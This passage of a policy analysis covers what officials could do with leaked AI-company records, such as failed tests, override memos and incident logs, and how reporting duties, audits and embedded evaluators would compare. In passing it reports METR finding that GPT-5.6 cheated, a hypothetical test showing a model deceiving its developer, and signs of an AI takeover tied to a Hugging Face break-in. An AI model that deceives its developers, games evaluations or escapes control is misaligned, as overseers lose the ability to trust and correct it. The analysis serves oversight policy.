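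Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, would let state laws stronger than the federal one survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She also wants audits of the use of AI systems to build their successors, and more incident reporting. She had not released the full text by the end of November. The July bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) notes that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee after that.

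Other proposals differ greatly in how useful they would make a leak. In September, the Senate negotiators discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and monitoring AI agents (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The institute's guidelines are normally voluntary, so a log showing that a company had ignored them would not by itself prove a violation.

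### Four hypothetical disclosures

The table shows what officials could do with four kinds of document under the laws in force in December 2026. The last column is a judgement based on those laws and on how officials behaved earlier that year, and a lawyer could reasonably disagree with it.

| Document | What it would prove | Official able to act | Legal ground | Highest plausible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
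| A failed test of an unreleased model | The model behaved dangerously under the test conditions, and the company had the result | The White House, or California's attorney general | No clear federal ground, but SB 53 if the company misled the state about the risk | Executive action (step 4) |
| A memo overriding a safety objection | A manager knew of the objection and went ahead | California's attorney general | SB 53, if the decision broke the company's published framework | Formal investigation (step 3) |
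| A log of an unreported incident | The incident happened, and staff knew by a certain date | California's attorney general or the European Commission | Duties to report incidents | Executive action (step 4), by the Commission |
| A record contradicting a public statement | The company had information that made its statement false | The FTC, the SEC or state attorneys general | Consumer-protection and securities law | Executive action (step 4) |

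The failed test could lead to stronger official action than its weak legal ground suggests, because the White House intervened over Mythos and GPT-5.6 without clear authority. But those interventions were about cyber attacks. If the test showed a model deceiving its developer, letters from Congress would be more likely than White House intervention, since METR's finding that GPT-5.6 cheated did not prevent its release. Under the Frontier Act, the same result could support a suspension, the sixth step, if the secretary could show that the danger was imminent.

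Managers may lawfully overrule their safety staff, so a memo in which a manager refuses a precaution would prove a violation only if the company had publicly committed to that precaution. The memo could even help the company if the manager gave good reasons. But anyone can understand such a memo, as Josh Hawley's response to Meta's chatbot rules showed, and it could lead a Senate committee to demand the rest of the correspondence.

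Failure to report an incident would be one of the easier violations to prove, because an official would only have to check whether a report had arrived. The company's best defence would be that the event did not meet the legal definition of an incident. The Commission could even withdraw the model, but a missing report seems unlikely to lead it to withdraw a model that many European businesses use, unless the log also showed that the danger was continuing.

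A record that contradicts a company's public statement about a model would give the largest number of officials grounds to act, because they would only have to decide whether the company had told the truth, not how dangerous the model was. The case against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica suggests that a settlement is more likely than a halt. A company could pay a fine and correct its statement without making the model any safer, so such a record might be the best document for starting a case and still do less for safety than a failed test that officials took seriously.

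Several documents together would be stronger evidence than any one of them. An official with a log of an incident, a memo about it and the company's public denial could show what happened, who knew and whether the company had lied.

### Reports without leaks

Officials could get many of these records without a leak if the law required companies to supply them. No employee would have to risk their job, and officials would get records from every large developer, not only those with a frightened or angry employee. They could also compare companies and see how common incidents are, which they can't learn from a single leaked log.

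The Frontier Act would make large developers report to the government every three months, by default, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Any developer would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one had occurred. The bill counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, but it does not define the term.

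This might have made a difference in the Hugging Face break-in. If the signs of a takeover that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, five days before the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Officials would then have had a chance to act before that attack, though they might not have acted in five days, or at all.

The main objection is that companies control what they report. Under the bill, the deadline would start only after a developer's own staff recognised an incident, and OpenAI says its staff did not understand the implications of what they saw in May. When the TREAD Act required carmakers to report fires, they described them in milder terms. A company can also comply by reporting so much routine detail that officials miss the important part.

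The bill would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The organisation would report at least every six months, and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not edit it first. It would also have to describe any limits on its access. METR and Redwood had much weaker terms in August, when OpenAI could decide what they published.

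But the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, though they could lose their licences for poor work. The public would see a summary and a redacted version of each report, but journalists could not use freedom-of-information law to get the rest.

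Audits are also better at catching repeated lapses than a single one. Suppose a company has 200 incident logs, and an auditor picks 20 at random to check whether the company reported the incidents it should have. If the company hid ten reportable incidents, the auditor has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If it hid only one, the chance is 10%. An engineer who worked on that incident already knows about it, so even a good audit system would benefit from a safe way for her to come forward.

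Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, could see some decisions as managers make them and ask questions at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host such evaluators in 2026. But the arrangement is voluntary, and evaluators can't make a company stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads Anthropic's share-offering documents as committing the company to host evaluators regardless of what competitors do, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. An evaluator who found a serious danger might therefore need to tell an official with the power to act on it.

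Reporting duties could also disappear. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is suing over a California law, and Transformer warns that the company's arguments could threaten AI transparency laws generally. If courts accept them, officials could lose many routine reports. Without a duty to report an incident, a company wouldn't break the law by failing to report it, so a leaked log would also be harder to use.
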